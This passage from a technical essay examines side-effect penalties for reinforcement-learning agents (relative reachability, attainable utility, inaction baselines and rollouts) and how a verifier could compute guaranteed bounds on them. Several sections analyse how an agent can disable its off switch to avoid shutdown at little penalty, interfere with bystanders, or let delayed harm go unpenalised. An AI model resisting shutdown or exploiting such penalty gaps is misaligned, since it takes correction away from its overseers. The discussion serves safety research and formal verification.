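|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
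| Attainable utility, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, no planning | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction, losses only | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

The starting-state agent blocked the pallet and the inaction agent put the vase back, as the theory predicts. They differed from the agent that passed everything only in their baseline, so the baseline is the likely cause. Relative reachability differed from that agent in several ways, but its failure on Offset agrees with the discounted results from the Vase level.

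The stepwise baseline does well on these levels, which were built to expose the faults of the alternatives. None of the levels has a hazard that the agent must keep steering away from. They also don't test whether the agent will stop a delayed effect it has already set in motion, as with the open door, and the stepwise baseline does badly in such cases.

### A definition of interference

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues makes the idea of interference precise. Set the task reward to zero, so that the agent receives only the auxiliary reward, meaning the bonus or penalty that is supposed to prevent side effects. The value of a policy π from the starting state s₀ is then

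W_π(s₀) = E[Σₖ γᵏ · r_aux(sₖ)]

Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if some policy π has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀). With no task, the agent has no good reason to depart from the baseline, so it should not be able to gain by doing so.

Their example has two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀. Action *a* takes it to x₁, from which it can't return, and action *b* keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always takes *a*. In the restaurant, the sushi is on the belt in x₀ and has been eaten in x₁. Future task 0 is to be in x₀, task 1 is to be in x₁, and their probabilities are F(0) and F(1).

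Both policies collect the same bonus at the start. After that, with the basic future-task bonus, the baseline policy earns γβF(1) and staying in x₀ earns γβ(F(0) + γF(1)). Staying is better whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.9, this holds if task 0 has a probability above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the tasks are equally likely, staying earns 0.855β and the baseline policy earns 0.45β. So the agent has a reason to interfere unless it is nearly certain that nobody will want the sushi later.

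Adding the imagined second agent, which starts from the baseline state x₁, removes the incentive to stay. The second agent can never reach x₀, so task 0 gives no reward. Staying then yields 0.405β, less than the 0.45β that the baseline policy still yields.

The general proof for deterministic models again uses *N* and *N′* for the step counts of the real and the imagined agent. The joint value γ^max(N, N′) can't exceed γ^N′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the baseline state, so N = N′ and it gets exactly γ^N′ for every task. No policy can therefore get a higher total over all tasks and steps than the baseline policy.

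Relative reachability with either inaction baseline has the same property in deterministic models, because the penalty is never negative and is zero for an agent that does nothing.

### Chance events that both courses share

The proof fails when transitions are random. In the earlier case of two independent runs that each reach a goal with probability ½, the joint value was 0.225. If the agent can first move to a state where success is certain, the joint value rises to 0.45. The agent therefore gains by departing from the baseline even when it has no task, which is an interference incentive.

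Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the correct comparison with a visitor who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere with the visitor in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent. So the comparison has to be with what this visitor was going to do, rather than with an average over possible visitors.

Suppose one agent does nothing, while another shuts the visitor out and then breaks the vase itself in 10 per cent of runs, independently of what the visitor would have done. There are three ways to calculate the loss:

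| Agent | Difference in averages | Independent runs | Shared chance events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Shuts the visitor out, breaks the vase itself | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last two columns give the probability that the vase breaks in the agent's run and survives in the baseline run. Comparing averages does not reveal the second agent's behaviour, because the vase survives 90 per cent of the time in both the agent's runs and the baseline runs. Comparing independent runs counts the visitor's clumsiness against the first agent. Only a comparison in which the visitor is equally clumsy in both runs distinguishes the two agents.

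*Counterfactual harm* (2022) defines harm relative to a default action. It uses a causal model with explicit random noise and keeps the noise the same in both courses of events. It proves that the default action then has zero expected harm in every such model, which does not hold in general when the two courses are run independently.

In a simulator, the designer can fix the random seed. Krakovna and colleagues find it unclear how to do this anywhere else. A verifier works on an explicit model and so has some of the simulator's advantage, but an ordinary MDP is not enough because it gives the probability of each outcome for each action but doesn't specify which outcomes of different actions would occur under the same random seed.

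*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) illustrates the gap with four possible outcomes. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. A random number between 0 and 1 can select the outcome if each outcome is assigned an interval as long as its probability. If the intervals are arranged in order of outcome number and outcome 2 occurred, the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5, so the alternative action would have led to outcome 3. If the intervals for outcomes 3 and 4 are swapped, the alternative would have led to outcome 4, even though both arrangements fit the same MDP.

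A verifier could allow for every causal model compatible with a given MDP. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute bounds on counterfactual probabilities that hold for all of these models. Calculating the bounds directly requires one variable for every way of assigning a next state to each state-action pair. The six-state vase model with three actions would need 6¹⁸ variables, or about 100 trillion. Lally et al. prove that the bounds reduce to formulas that are quick to evaluate.

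Such bounds can be too wide to use. In one of their small examples, two outcomes with ordinary probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 each get counterfactual bounds of 0 and 1. The visitor example has the same problem. If the model specifies only that the vase breaks 10 per cent of the time in either course of events, the chance that the second agent broke a vase that would have survived could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent.

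To narrow the bounds, Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. One is counterfactual stability, which means roughly that an outcome stays the same under another action unless that action makes a different outcome relatively more likely. In their example, the two assumptions bring the bounds to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. But stability would be a bad assumption for the visitor. If the model records only "broken" or "intact", both courses have the same probabilities, so stability implies that any vase the agent broke would have broken anyway. The calculated loss is then zero, and the agent that shuts the visitor out passes. Whoever writes the world model therefore has to specify the visitor's clumsiness as a separate event from the agent's, and as the same in both courses.

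Similar decisions arise with chaotic processes. Lindner and colleagues point out that where small disturbances grow, almost any action leads to a future very different from the one that would follow inaction. Either the agent stops acting, or the penalty is too weak to prevent real side effects. A model that simulates the weather in detail would have this problem. Treating the weather as a chance event shared by both courses of events would avoid it, but would also leave out any real effect the agent had on the weather.

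### When doing nothing means a crash

All of this assumes that doing nothing is a reasonable point of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues raise the objection themselves, using the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too.

In relative reachability, the loss for each state can't exceed that state's reachability from the baseline, so the score can't exceed the baseline's average reachability. If the average after a crash is 0.03, every possible policy satisfies a limit of 0.05. A verifier could correctly prove that a policy meets the limit, but the proof would be useless because the limit doesn't rule out any policy.

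Counting all changes leads to the opposite failure. Suppose attainable utility uses a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the car is intact, and the car will crash on the next step unless the agent steers it to safety. Steering safely gets the same ratio of 9 as disabling the off switch did in the earlier example, so a measure that counts all changes penalises the agent for staying on the road as well as for escaping shutdown.

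If the car starts at rest, the inaction baseline avoids the problem, because the car would still be parked where the journey began. Lindner and colleagues note that the problem returns if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy. Vika argues in the discussion of the 2020 post that it represents what happens by default, whether good or bad, and serves only to filter out effects the agent did not cause. That is a sensible way to avoid interference. In the winding road example, however, the car is moving because the agent drove it there, so the agent helped cause the crash that happens by default.

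The obvious fix is a better default, such as following the road. The formal definition of interference allows any baseline policy, and a verifier can evaluate a lane-keeping controller in the model as easily as a policy of doing nothing, but somebody has to write the controller. Krakovna and colleagues expect such defaults to be hard to define without reference to the task, and Lindner and colleagues describe safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem. A verifier can at least expose a bad choice by reporting the baseline's average reachability next to the bound on the loss. A guaranteed loss below 0.05 is informative when the baseline average is 0.87, as in the vase model, but trivial when it is 0.03.

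## Effects that appear after the penalty has been computed

The stepwise inaction baseline covers only one step, so it can miss damage that an action causes later. In their relative reachability paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Right after the action, the vase is still intact, so there is little to penalise. When the vase later falls off the end, it would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing on its latest step, so the baseline also includes the broken vase and the agent receives no penalty for it.

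A model with four states shows how much the one-step comparison misses. The vase is on a shelf, on the first square of a belt, on the second square, or broken. The agent can move it from the shelf to the first square and lift it back from either square. If the agent does nothing, a vase on the belt moves one square per step, and from the second square it falls off and breaks.

With γ = 0.9, putting the vase on the belt lowers the reachability of the shelf state from 1 to 0.9 and makes the other three states easier to reach. The relative reachability penalty is therefore 0.1/4 = 0.025. The agent then does nothing for two steps, at zero penalty, and the vase breaks. Comparing the broken vase directly with the vase on the shelf gives a penalty of 2.71/4 = 0.678.

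The first score is so low because reachability depends on what the agent could do, and the agent could still have lifted the vase off. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper on future tasks uses a different example, a vase dropped from a high-rise building. If nobody can catch the vase, it can't get back to the shelf. Reachability therefore falls as soon as the agent lets go, and a one-step comparison records at least part of the loss. The comparison is least reliable for damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't.

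### Disabling the off switch one step early

The same gap lets an agent avoid shutdown with only a small penalty. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, the agent will be switched off unless it disables the off switch within its first two steps. The only auxiliary reward is again 1 for every step the agent is on. Turner and colleagues put the value of disabling the switch on the first step at 1/(1 − γ) and the value of waiting at γ/(1 − γ), since the agent could still disable the switch on the second step. The penalty for disabling it on the first step is the difference, 1. If disabling the switch were instead compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996.

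The penalty should be even lower than the paper calculates. The agent is still on while it waits, so by the paper's definition it also collects the reward for that step. Both actions are then worth 1/(1 − γ), and the penalty for disabling the switch early is 0.

The Correction level in the same paper tests this. Unless the agent touches the off switch, the episode ends after two steps, before the agent can reach its goal. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task. The model-free version of attainable utility, which doesn't plan, failed this level because it compares values only one step apart.

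Increasing the penalty weight λ doesn't solve the problem. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those weights it never ends an episode by reaching a goal. The agent can't collect auxiliary reward after the episode ends, so PENALTY equals SCALE and reaching the goal earns 1 − λ, which is negative. The agent passes Correction at those weights only because it has no incentive to reach the goal.

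The agents that planned ahead compared outcomes over a longer period. For each candidate action, they modelled taking it and then doing nothing until step 9. With the stepwise baseline, they compared the auxiliary values at that point with those after doing nothing throughout. If the action prevents shutdown, the agent is still on at step 9, whereas if it does nothing throughout, it has been off for several steps and can't collect anything. The full attainable-utility agent accepted shutdown because this difference is large.

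Planning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because the baseline also has to run forward to detect the delayed effect. The version with the starting-state baseline also modelled the agent's action up to step 9, but it failed Correction because it compared the result with the values at the start of the episode, when the agent was on and could still reach the switch.

Later papers have added little to this remedy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* repeats the example and the longer comparison unchanged. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still bases its side-effects penalty on the one-step difference Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅). Such a penalty is vulnerable to the same timing problem, because the agent can act at a time when doing nothing would still leave its options open.

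### Inaction rollouts

Continuing a course of events with the agent doing nothing is called an inaction rollout. Turner and colleagues compare two rollouts at a single later time. This is simple to compute, but as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it misses any effect that appears after that time. Their alternative covers every later step. They replace each attainable value Vₓ(s) with a rollout value:

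RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after *k* further steps of doing nothing, starting with s₀ = s. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is a weighted average of what the agent could still attain at each point if it had done nothing until then. In a deterministic model, a program can compute it recursively:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Vₓ(s) + γ · RVₓ(I(s))

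I(s) is the state that follows *s* when the agent does nothing. The paper prints the recursion with an extra factor of 1 − γ on the last term, which makes the recursion inconsistent with the paper's own sum. With γ = 0.9, a state that never changes would have a rollout value of about 0.11 · Vₓ(s) under the printed version, instead of Vₓ(s).

In the belt model, a vase on the shelf stays there, so its rollout values are the ordinary reachabilities. Once the agent has put the vase on the belt, the rollout gives a weight of 0.1 to the first square, 0.09 to the second and 0.81 to the broken vase. The rollout value for getting the vase back to the shelf is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.171, where the baseline has 1. Averaged over all four target states, the loss is 0.547. The choice of comparison makes a large difference to the score:

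| When the two courses of events are compared | Score for putting the vase on the belt |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the action | 0.025 |
| One step later | 0.048 |
| At any single time two or more steps later | 0.678 |
| At all later times, using rollout values | 0.547 |

A comparison at one later time works well here if the designer knows that the vase takes two steps to break. Turner and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the length of the rollout, provided it was long enough to include the relevant events, which means two steps in Correction. The right length is unknown in a model whose hazards nobody has listed. A single comparison can also miss a temporary effect that has ended by the chosen time.

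Rollout values average over time before comparing, so an early gain can cancel part of a later loss. In the belt model, putting the vase on the belt makes both belt squares easier to reach at first, which slightly reduces the score. *(In)action rollouts* describes a stricter version that compares the two courses at each step and then averages, which gives 0.556 instead of 0.547. The difference is small here, but it could be large if an action closed off an option for a while and made it available later, when it would otherwise have disappeared.

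A verifier could use the stricter version without losing any guarantees, because averaging before the comparison cannot increase the total, whether the measure counts only losses or all changes. A proof that the stricter score is below 0.1 therefore also proves that the ordinary rollout score is below 0.1.

### How long a rollout has to be

The sum in the rollout value has no last term, so a program that simulates the rollout has to stop somewhere. The state after *k* steps has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the rollout stops after step *H*, the weight it leaves out is

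(1 − γ)(γᴴ⁺¹ + γᴴ⁺² + …) = γᴴ⁺¹

At γ = 0.996, a rollout value cut off after nine steps leaves out about 96 per cent of its weight (0.996¹⁰ = 0.961). This does not affect the *Conservative Agency* results, which use a single comparison instead of a sum, but that paper's settings cannot be relied on to approximate the recursive formula well. To leave out less than 1 per cent, a rollout needs about 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 1,149 at 0.996.

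Reachability is always between 0 and 1, so the steps omitted from a shortened rollout can change the relative reachability score by at most their total weight, γᴴ⁺¹. Adding γᴴ⁺¹ to the shortened rollout's score therefore gives a sound upper bound on the true score. In the belt model, stopping after one step, just before the vase breaks, gives a score of 0.005, which makes the action look almost harmless. Adding the omitted weight of 0.81 gives an upper bound of 0.815. The true score is 0.547, so the bound is correct, but with this much weight omitted it is too loose to show that any action stays within a limit of 0.1.

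Attainable utility needs longer rollouts because its values can be larger. If auxiliary rewards are between 0 and 1 per step and γ is 0.996, each value can be as high as 250. A nine-step rollout could then omit as much as 240 of that value, before any division by SCALE. Reducing the omitted amount to 0.01 would take about 2,527 steps.

A verifier can sometimes avoid these long simulations. In the belt model, once the vase is broken, the state stays the same if the agent does nothing, so every later term in the sum has the same value and the verifier can add them all exactly. This works whenever both rollouts settle into a fixed state. A model with a clock or regular traffic never settles, but if it is finite and deterministic, it eventually repeats, and the verifier can then sum over the cycle, though the cycle may be very long.

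Three horizons affect the result: the length of the rollout, the length of the episode, and the discount factor inside the auxiliary value, which determines how much distant options count. In *Conservative Agency*, rollouts run until step 9, episodes last up to 20 steps, and the auxiliary values use γ = 0.996. Suppose an agent on its first step puts a vase on a longer belt, and the vase will fall off at step 15. At step 9 the agent could still lift the vase off, so the comparison shows little loss even though the vase breaks well within the episode.

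Longer rollouts don't compensate for an auxiliary value that discounts too steeply. If the auxiliary value uses γ = 0.9, an option 50 steps away is worth only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, so losing it would hardly affect the score. Turner and colleagues also found that low discount factors substantially penalized ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values then depended mainly on the agent's immediate surroundings. On the box level, their model-free agent did best with a discount factor of about 0.996. Discount factors closer to 1 made the auxiliary values harder to learn. A verifier that computes exact values from a model would avoid this problem, but the specification would still have to state all three horizons.

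### The open door

An inaction rollout assumes that the agent will do nothing after its latest action. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. The agent has to open the door to get out, and the wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

When the agent opens the door, the rollout from that state ends with a broken vase, because an agent that does nothing never closes the door. In the baseline rollout, the agent stays at home, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact. The agent therefore receives a penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, whatever it does next. One step later, doing nothing already leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no reason to prevent the damage.

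The comparison below counts only the vase. The difference is 1 each time the vase ends up broken in one course of events and intact in the other.

| Comparison | Leaves the door open | Closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with inaction rollouts, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise with inaction rollouts, all changes | 1 | 2 |
| Stepwise with rollouts of the agent's own policy, losses only | 1 | 0 |
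| Inaction since the start, at the end of the episode | 1 | 0 |

Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so saving it is a second change. A measure that counts all changes therefore penalizes closing the door more than leaving it open. Attainable utility in its usual form would give the agent this reason to let the vase break.

Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the baseline should run from the beginning of the episode. In that baseline the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent is penalized if the vase breaks and can avoid the penalty by closing the door. This baseline brings back the incentive for offsetting, which they propose to control through the task reward.

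Their argument is about incentives in training, but it is at least as strong for a specification. With stepwise inaction rollouts, both routes include a step that scores 1. A limit below 1 on each step would keep the agent at home, and a limit of 1 would let it leave the door open, so no limit allows only the safe trip. If the baseline runs from the start, any limit between 0 and 1 allows the safe trip and rules out the harmful one.

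Lindner and colleagues criticise the same assumption with the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent can take off but can't prepare for its landing, so the penalty may include a fall that would never happen. They suggest other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy. If that policy closes the door, opening it scores 0 in the table above.

In training, this suggestion makes the penalty for an action depend on a policy that is still changing. A verifier usually receives a finished policy, so it could apply the suggestion more easily. It would also have to check that the agent follows that policy, since opening the door is acceptable only if the agent then closes it.

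Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next τ steps and compares the result with doing nothing for the same period. An agent that closes the door within that period avoids the penalty for the vase. The agent also has an incentive to undo parts of its task within the period, although Naiff and Goel think some short-term offsetting may be acceptable or even useful. The penalty still doesn't count effects that appear after τ steps.

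### What a proof over a finite horizon could cover

Suppose a verifier uses stepwise inaction rollouts of *H* steps and checks that the score stays below a limit *b* at every step of each rollout. This proves that if the agent stopped after any one of its actions, its options would be less than *b* worse over the next *H* steps than if it had stopped one action earlier. The proof doesn't cover effects that appear after step *H*, and it doesn't directly limit the combined effect of several actions.

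In a deterministic model, the verifier can bound the combined effect of several actions by adding up the loss from each one. It finds each loss by comparing stopping just before the action with stopping just after it. At any given later time, the total loss can't exceed the sum of these losses, so if each is at most *b*, the total for *T* actions is at most *T* · *b*. With 20 actions and a limit of 0.05 each, this bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Proving a total loss of at most 0.05 this way would require a limit of 0.0025 on each action.

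The rollouts must also be long enough for the comparisons to refer to the same moment. In a 20-step episode, the rollout after the first action must run for another 19 steps to reach the end. Even then, the sum may be far too high. In the door example, opening the door adds a loss of 1 and closing it doesn't subtract that loss, although the vase ends up intact.

For a fixed policy, it is simpler to compare its whole run with one in which the agent never acts, but this comparison also needs a rollout at the end. If the agent's last action puts the vase on the belt, the vase is still intact in the final state and the agent could still save it, so the penalty is low. The verifier should therefore continue both runs with the agent doing nothing. This assumption is realistic because the agent has finished its work and won't be there to lift the vase off.

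With rollout values, such a proof could cover *H* steps after the end of the episode exactly and allow for everything later by adding γᴴ⁺¹ to the score. A larger *H* makes that allowance smaller, but the world model must then stay accurate for longer. With a model error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues calculate falls to about 32 per cent over 1,149 steps.

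## Computing guaranteed bounds on the scores

The scores so far used exact attainable values, which are easy to compute by hand in a model with four or six states. In a larger model, a program usually has to approximate them, and a verifier then needs to know how far off each approximation could be and in which direction. If the program overestimates what the agent can still reach after breaking something, the penalty is too low and a harmful policy can pass.

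### Value iteration and when it can stop

The usual method is value iteration, which gives every state a starting value and then updates all the values in repeated sweeps. For the reachability of a target *y*, each sweep keeps the value of *y* at 1 and gives every other state γ times the average value of its successors under the best action.

Starting values of 0 produce estimates that rise towards the true values, and starting values of 1 produce estimates that fall towards them. In the six-state vase model with γ = 0.9, the estimates for reaching "A, intact" are:

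| Sweeps | From "B, intact", starting at 0 | From "B, intact", starting at 1 | From "B, broken", starting at 0 | From "B, broken", starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.349 |
| 44 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.0097 |

If the values start at 0, the estimate after *n* sweeps is the best any policy can do within *n* steps, so it is never too high. Starting them at 1 counts every case still unsettled after *n* steps as a success, so the estimate is never too low.

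Many programs run only one of these sequences and stop when a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold, but the estimate can still be far from the true value. Suppose a robot can keep trying a jammed door that opens once in 10,000 attempts. Without discounting, the robot is certain to get through eventually, so the reachability of the next room is 1. The first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0001, and a program with a threshold of 0.001 stops there. If the robot then wrecks the door, the program records a loss of 0.0001 for that room, when the true loss is 1.

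Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that this stopping rule can give arbitrarily wrong results for undiscounted reachability, however small the threshold.

With discounting, the same rule can provide a guarantee if the program also reports an error bound. Each sweep shrinks the largest difference between two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ. If the last sweep changed no value by more than δ, all later sweeps together can change a value by at most

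γδ + γ²δ + γ³δ + … = γδ/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9, the remaining error is at most 9 times the last change. At γ = 0.996, the discount factor in *Conservative Agency*, it can be up to 249 times the last change, so a program that stops when the last change is 0.001 could still be off by as much as 0.249. Without discounting, the formula gives no finite bound.

### What certifies each side

A verifier doesn't have to trust the program that produced the values. For discounted reachability of *y*, suppose someone supplies a number U(x) for every state, with U(y) at least 1 and

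U(x) ≥ γ · max over actions of (average U of the next state)

for every other state. This is the Bellman inequality, and it makes U an upper bound on the true reachability everywhere. To see why, apply a sweep to U. By assumption, no value rises. Lower inputs to a sweep never produce higher outputs, so no value rises in later sweeps either. The sweeps approach the true reachability, which therefore can't be above U. A checker needs only one pass through the model to confirm the inequality, however long the search for U took.

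In the vase model with "A, intact" as the target, U could be 1 for all three intact states and 0 for all three broken ones. The inequality holds because 0.9 × 1 is less than 1 and no action leads from a broken state to an intact one. This certificate proves that once the vase is broken, the target is unreachable. Its bound of 1 for "B, intact" is loose, since the true value is 0.81.

Any policy gives a lower bound, because the best policy does at least as well. Going from B to C to A reaches the target in two steps and gives a lower bound of 0.81. Staying at B gives a lower bound of 0, which is correct but useless. The solver therefore has to find a good policy, but the checker only has to evaluate it.

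*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) develops certificates of this kind for undiscounted reachability and expected total rewards. The method also works for discounted reachability if the model is changed so that the process moves to a dead end with probability 1 − γ at every step. The probability of avoiding this dead end for *N* steps is then γᴺ, so the ordinary probability of reaching the target in the new model equals the discounted reachability in the old one. The same change turns a discounted sum of non-negative auxiliary rewards into an expected total reward, so the method also covers attainable utility.

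### From bounds on values to bounds on the penalty

Let L and U be lower and upper bounds on reachability. Relative reachability grows with what the agent could reach from the baseline state *s′* and shrinks with what it can reach from its current state *s*. Its upper bound therefore combines the upper value at the baseline with the lower value at the current state, and its lower bound does the reverse:

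upper bound = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(U(s′; x) − L(s; x), 0)

lower bound = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(L(s′; x) − U(s; x), 0)

If the upper bound on the penalty is below the specification's limit, the verifier has proved that this step complies. If the lower bound is above the limit, it has proved a violation. Otherwise it must compute the values more precisely. When every interval from L to U is at most *w* wide, the two bounds on the penalty are at most 2*w* apart. The first step of the detour in the vase model scores 0.045, so intervals no wider than 0.002 are enough to prove that it stays within a limit of 0.05.

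For a measure that counts all changes, the largest possible difference for each auxiliary reward is the greater of U(s′) − L(s) and U(s) − L(s′). Attainable utility also divides by SCALE, so its upper bound is the highest possible PENALTY divided by the lowest possible SCALE. The direct move in the vase model, for example, scores 9.9/18.1 = 0.547. If each of the four underlying values is known only to within ±0.05, PENALTY is between 9.7 and 10.1, SCALE is between 18.0 and 18.2, and the ratio is between 0.533 and 0.561.

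The bounds also extend to inaction rollouts. The rollout's weights are never negative, so averaging the lower bounds gives a lower bound, and likewise for the upper bounds. If the rollout stops early, the verifier adds the allowance for the omitted steps.

The future-task measure needs more care when transitions are random, because its joint value depends on the slower of two independent runs. Since max(N, N′) is at least as large as either step count and at most their sum, the joint value satisfies

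V(s) · V(s′) ≤ V(s, s′) ≤ min(V(s), V(s′))

In the earlier example, each run had a value of 0.45 and the joint value was 0.225. The formula places the joint value between 0.2025 and 0.45. A verifier could use these bounds instead of building a model of both runs together, though the upper bound is twice the true value here.

A verifier can treat the two sides of a difference separately only because relative reachability compares two averages, each with its own best policy. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies specifications that relate several probabilities to each other. Verification is undecidable for the existing general languages for writing such specifications for MDPs, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. It becomes possible if the specification only compares probabilities such as those of reaching different targets, because once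 the policies are fixed, a program can compute each probability separately in the original model.

The difficulty of the computation also depends on whether the targets share a policy. Gerlach and colleagues give polynomial-time algorithms for some comparisons that allow a separate policy for each target. Deciding whether one policy can reach every target in a list with certainty is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems. Relative reachability avoids this difficulty by measuring options one at a time, but an agent with enough fuel to reach either of two towns, but not both, then keeps full credit for each.

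The visitor example requires comparing individual runs, which is harder than comparing averages because the verifier needs a model that tracks the two runs together. Gerlach and colleagues call this construction self-composition and say it takes a lot of computation even for fixed policies.

### Forty-four sweeps or one search

In the vase model, iteration from above also wastes computation on states where the vase is broken. The robot can never reach an intact state from there, but each sweep only multiplies the estimate by 0.9. The estimate is 0.0108 after 43 sweeps and 0.0097 after 44, so it takes 44 sweeps to certify a value below 0.01.

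A graph search that starts at "A, intact" and works backwards along every transition with positive probability finds only the three intact states. The reachability of "A, intact" from the broken states is therefore exactly 0, and the program can fix those values before its first sweep.

Without this search, the slow decline can leave a harmless action with a high upper bound on its penalty. Suppose the vase was already broken when the robot arrived, and the robot walks from A to C. The true score is 0.1/6 = 0.017, because the robot is now one step away from A. The three intact states are unreachable from both positions, so they should contribute nothing. But the upper bound on the penalty uses the upper values at the baseline, and after 10 sweeps these still give each intact state a reachability of 0.349. Together the three states add 0.174 to the bound, raising it to 0.191. If the specification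 limits the score to 0.1, the verifier needs 18 sweeps to show that the action is within the limit.

For models too large to list state by state, a search can work on compressed sets of states called binary decision diagrams. The model checker in *iSMC* (2026) has a separate verifier that checks the sequence of operations the solver performed on these diagrams. The model checker answers yes-or-no questions, so it could certify which options are no longer available but not how much the remaining ones are worth.

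### Loops in undiscounted reachability

Without discounting (γ = 1), iteration from above may never improve the bound. The robot can stay among the broken states forever, so each sweep leaves their starting value of 1 unchanged. The estimate for "A, intact" remains a sound but uninformative upper bound. Graph search solves this case by setting the broken states' values to 0.

It does not help when a loop contains states from which the target is reachable. Suppose a vase is cracked, and the robot can either wait or attempt a repair that succeeds half the time and otherwise destroys the vase. The true reachability of "repaired" is ½. If the estimate starts at 1, waiting keeps it at 1 and repairing gives ½, so the maximum stays at 1 in every sweep. This happens because the robot can postpone the repair forever, and the value of waiting is just the previous estimate, which treats success as certain.

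Interval iteration handles such loops before computing any estimates. It merges each group of states in which the agent can remain indefinitely into one state. It then removes the actions that only keep the agent there, or treats the merged state as a dead end if no action leaves it. For the cracked vase, only the repair remains, so the lower and upper estimates both reach ½. The program updates both estimates together and stops when they are close enough. The gap between them bounds the error.

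Loops are more dangerous in a lower bound, because a bound that is too high at the current state can hide a loss. With discounting, reversing the Bellman inequality is enough, so the proposed values are sound lower bounds if a sweep lowers none of them. Without discounting, this test can accept false values. For example, if every broken state is assigned a reachability of 1 to "A, intact", a sweep leaves all three values at 1.

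Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by also requiring a ranking function. The certificate includes a policy and a number for each state. The target has the number 0, and every other state's number must be at least one more than the smallest number among its possible successors under the policy. Any state with a positive lower value must have a finite number, which shows that the policy has some path from that state to the target. The false certificate for the broken vase fails because the broken states lead only to each other, so the one with the smallest number would need a successor with a smaller number. In a second version of the certificate, the checker works out suitable actions from the values, so the solver doesn't have to supply the policy.

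### Rounding errors and machine-checked solvers

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round. If a target is three steps away at γ = 0.9 and a program keeps two decimal places, the true reachability of 0.729 rounds to 0.73, which is no longer a lower bound. It also fails the reversed Bellman inequality, since 0.9 × 0.81 is less than 0.73. Rounding down to 0.72 gives a sound bound. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the errors are much smaller, but the inequality can fail in the same way.

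One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Kohlen and colleagues used this method to build an interval iteration program with a machine-checked proof of soundness. They formalised the algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every inference, and extended the proof to code in LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine instructions. They had reason to verify the code as well as the algorithm, because an existing tool's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs, and the published description of another sound algorithm contains an omission that causes trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models.

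The proof guarantees that the two outputs enclose the true probability whenever the program stops, but not that they get close together, because rounding outward can keep them apart. In tests on 49 benchmark problems with one million to 100 million states, they always came within the requested 10⁻⁶, and the program's speed was comparable to that of unverified programs. The code that merges loops, reads the model and converts its probabilities is unverified, so an error there could still produce a wrong answer.

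Chatterjee and colleagues leave the solver unverified and check its certificates instead. Their checker has a soundness proof in Isabelle/HOL and uses exact fractions. The solver can use fast floating-point arithmetic, but with ordinary rounding it produced many invalid certificates. Directed rounding helped, as did smoothing, in which each sweep mixes the new values with the old ones. A solver that used exact fractions throughout produced only valid certificates, but it ran out of time or memory on some problems. Together, the exact solver and the best floating-point one solved and certified 396 of 447 test problems. The certificates also exposed bugs in the solver while the team was writing it.

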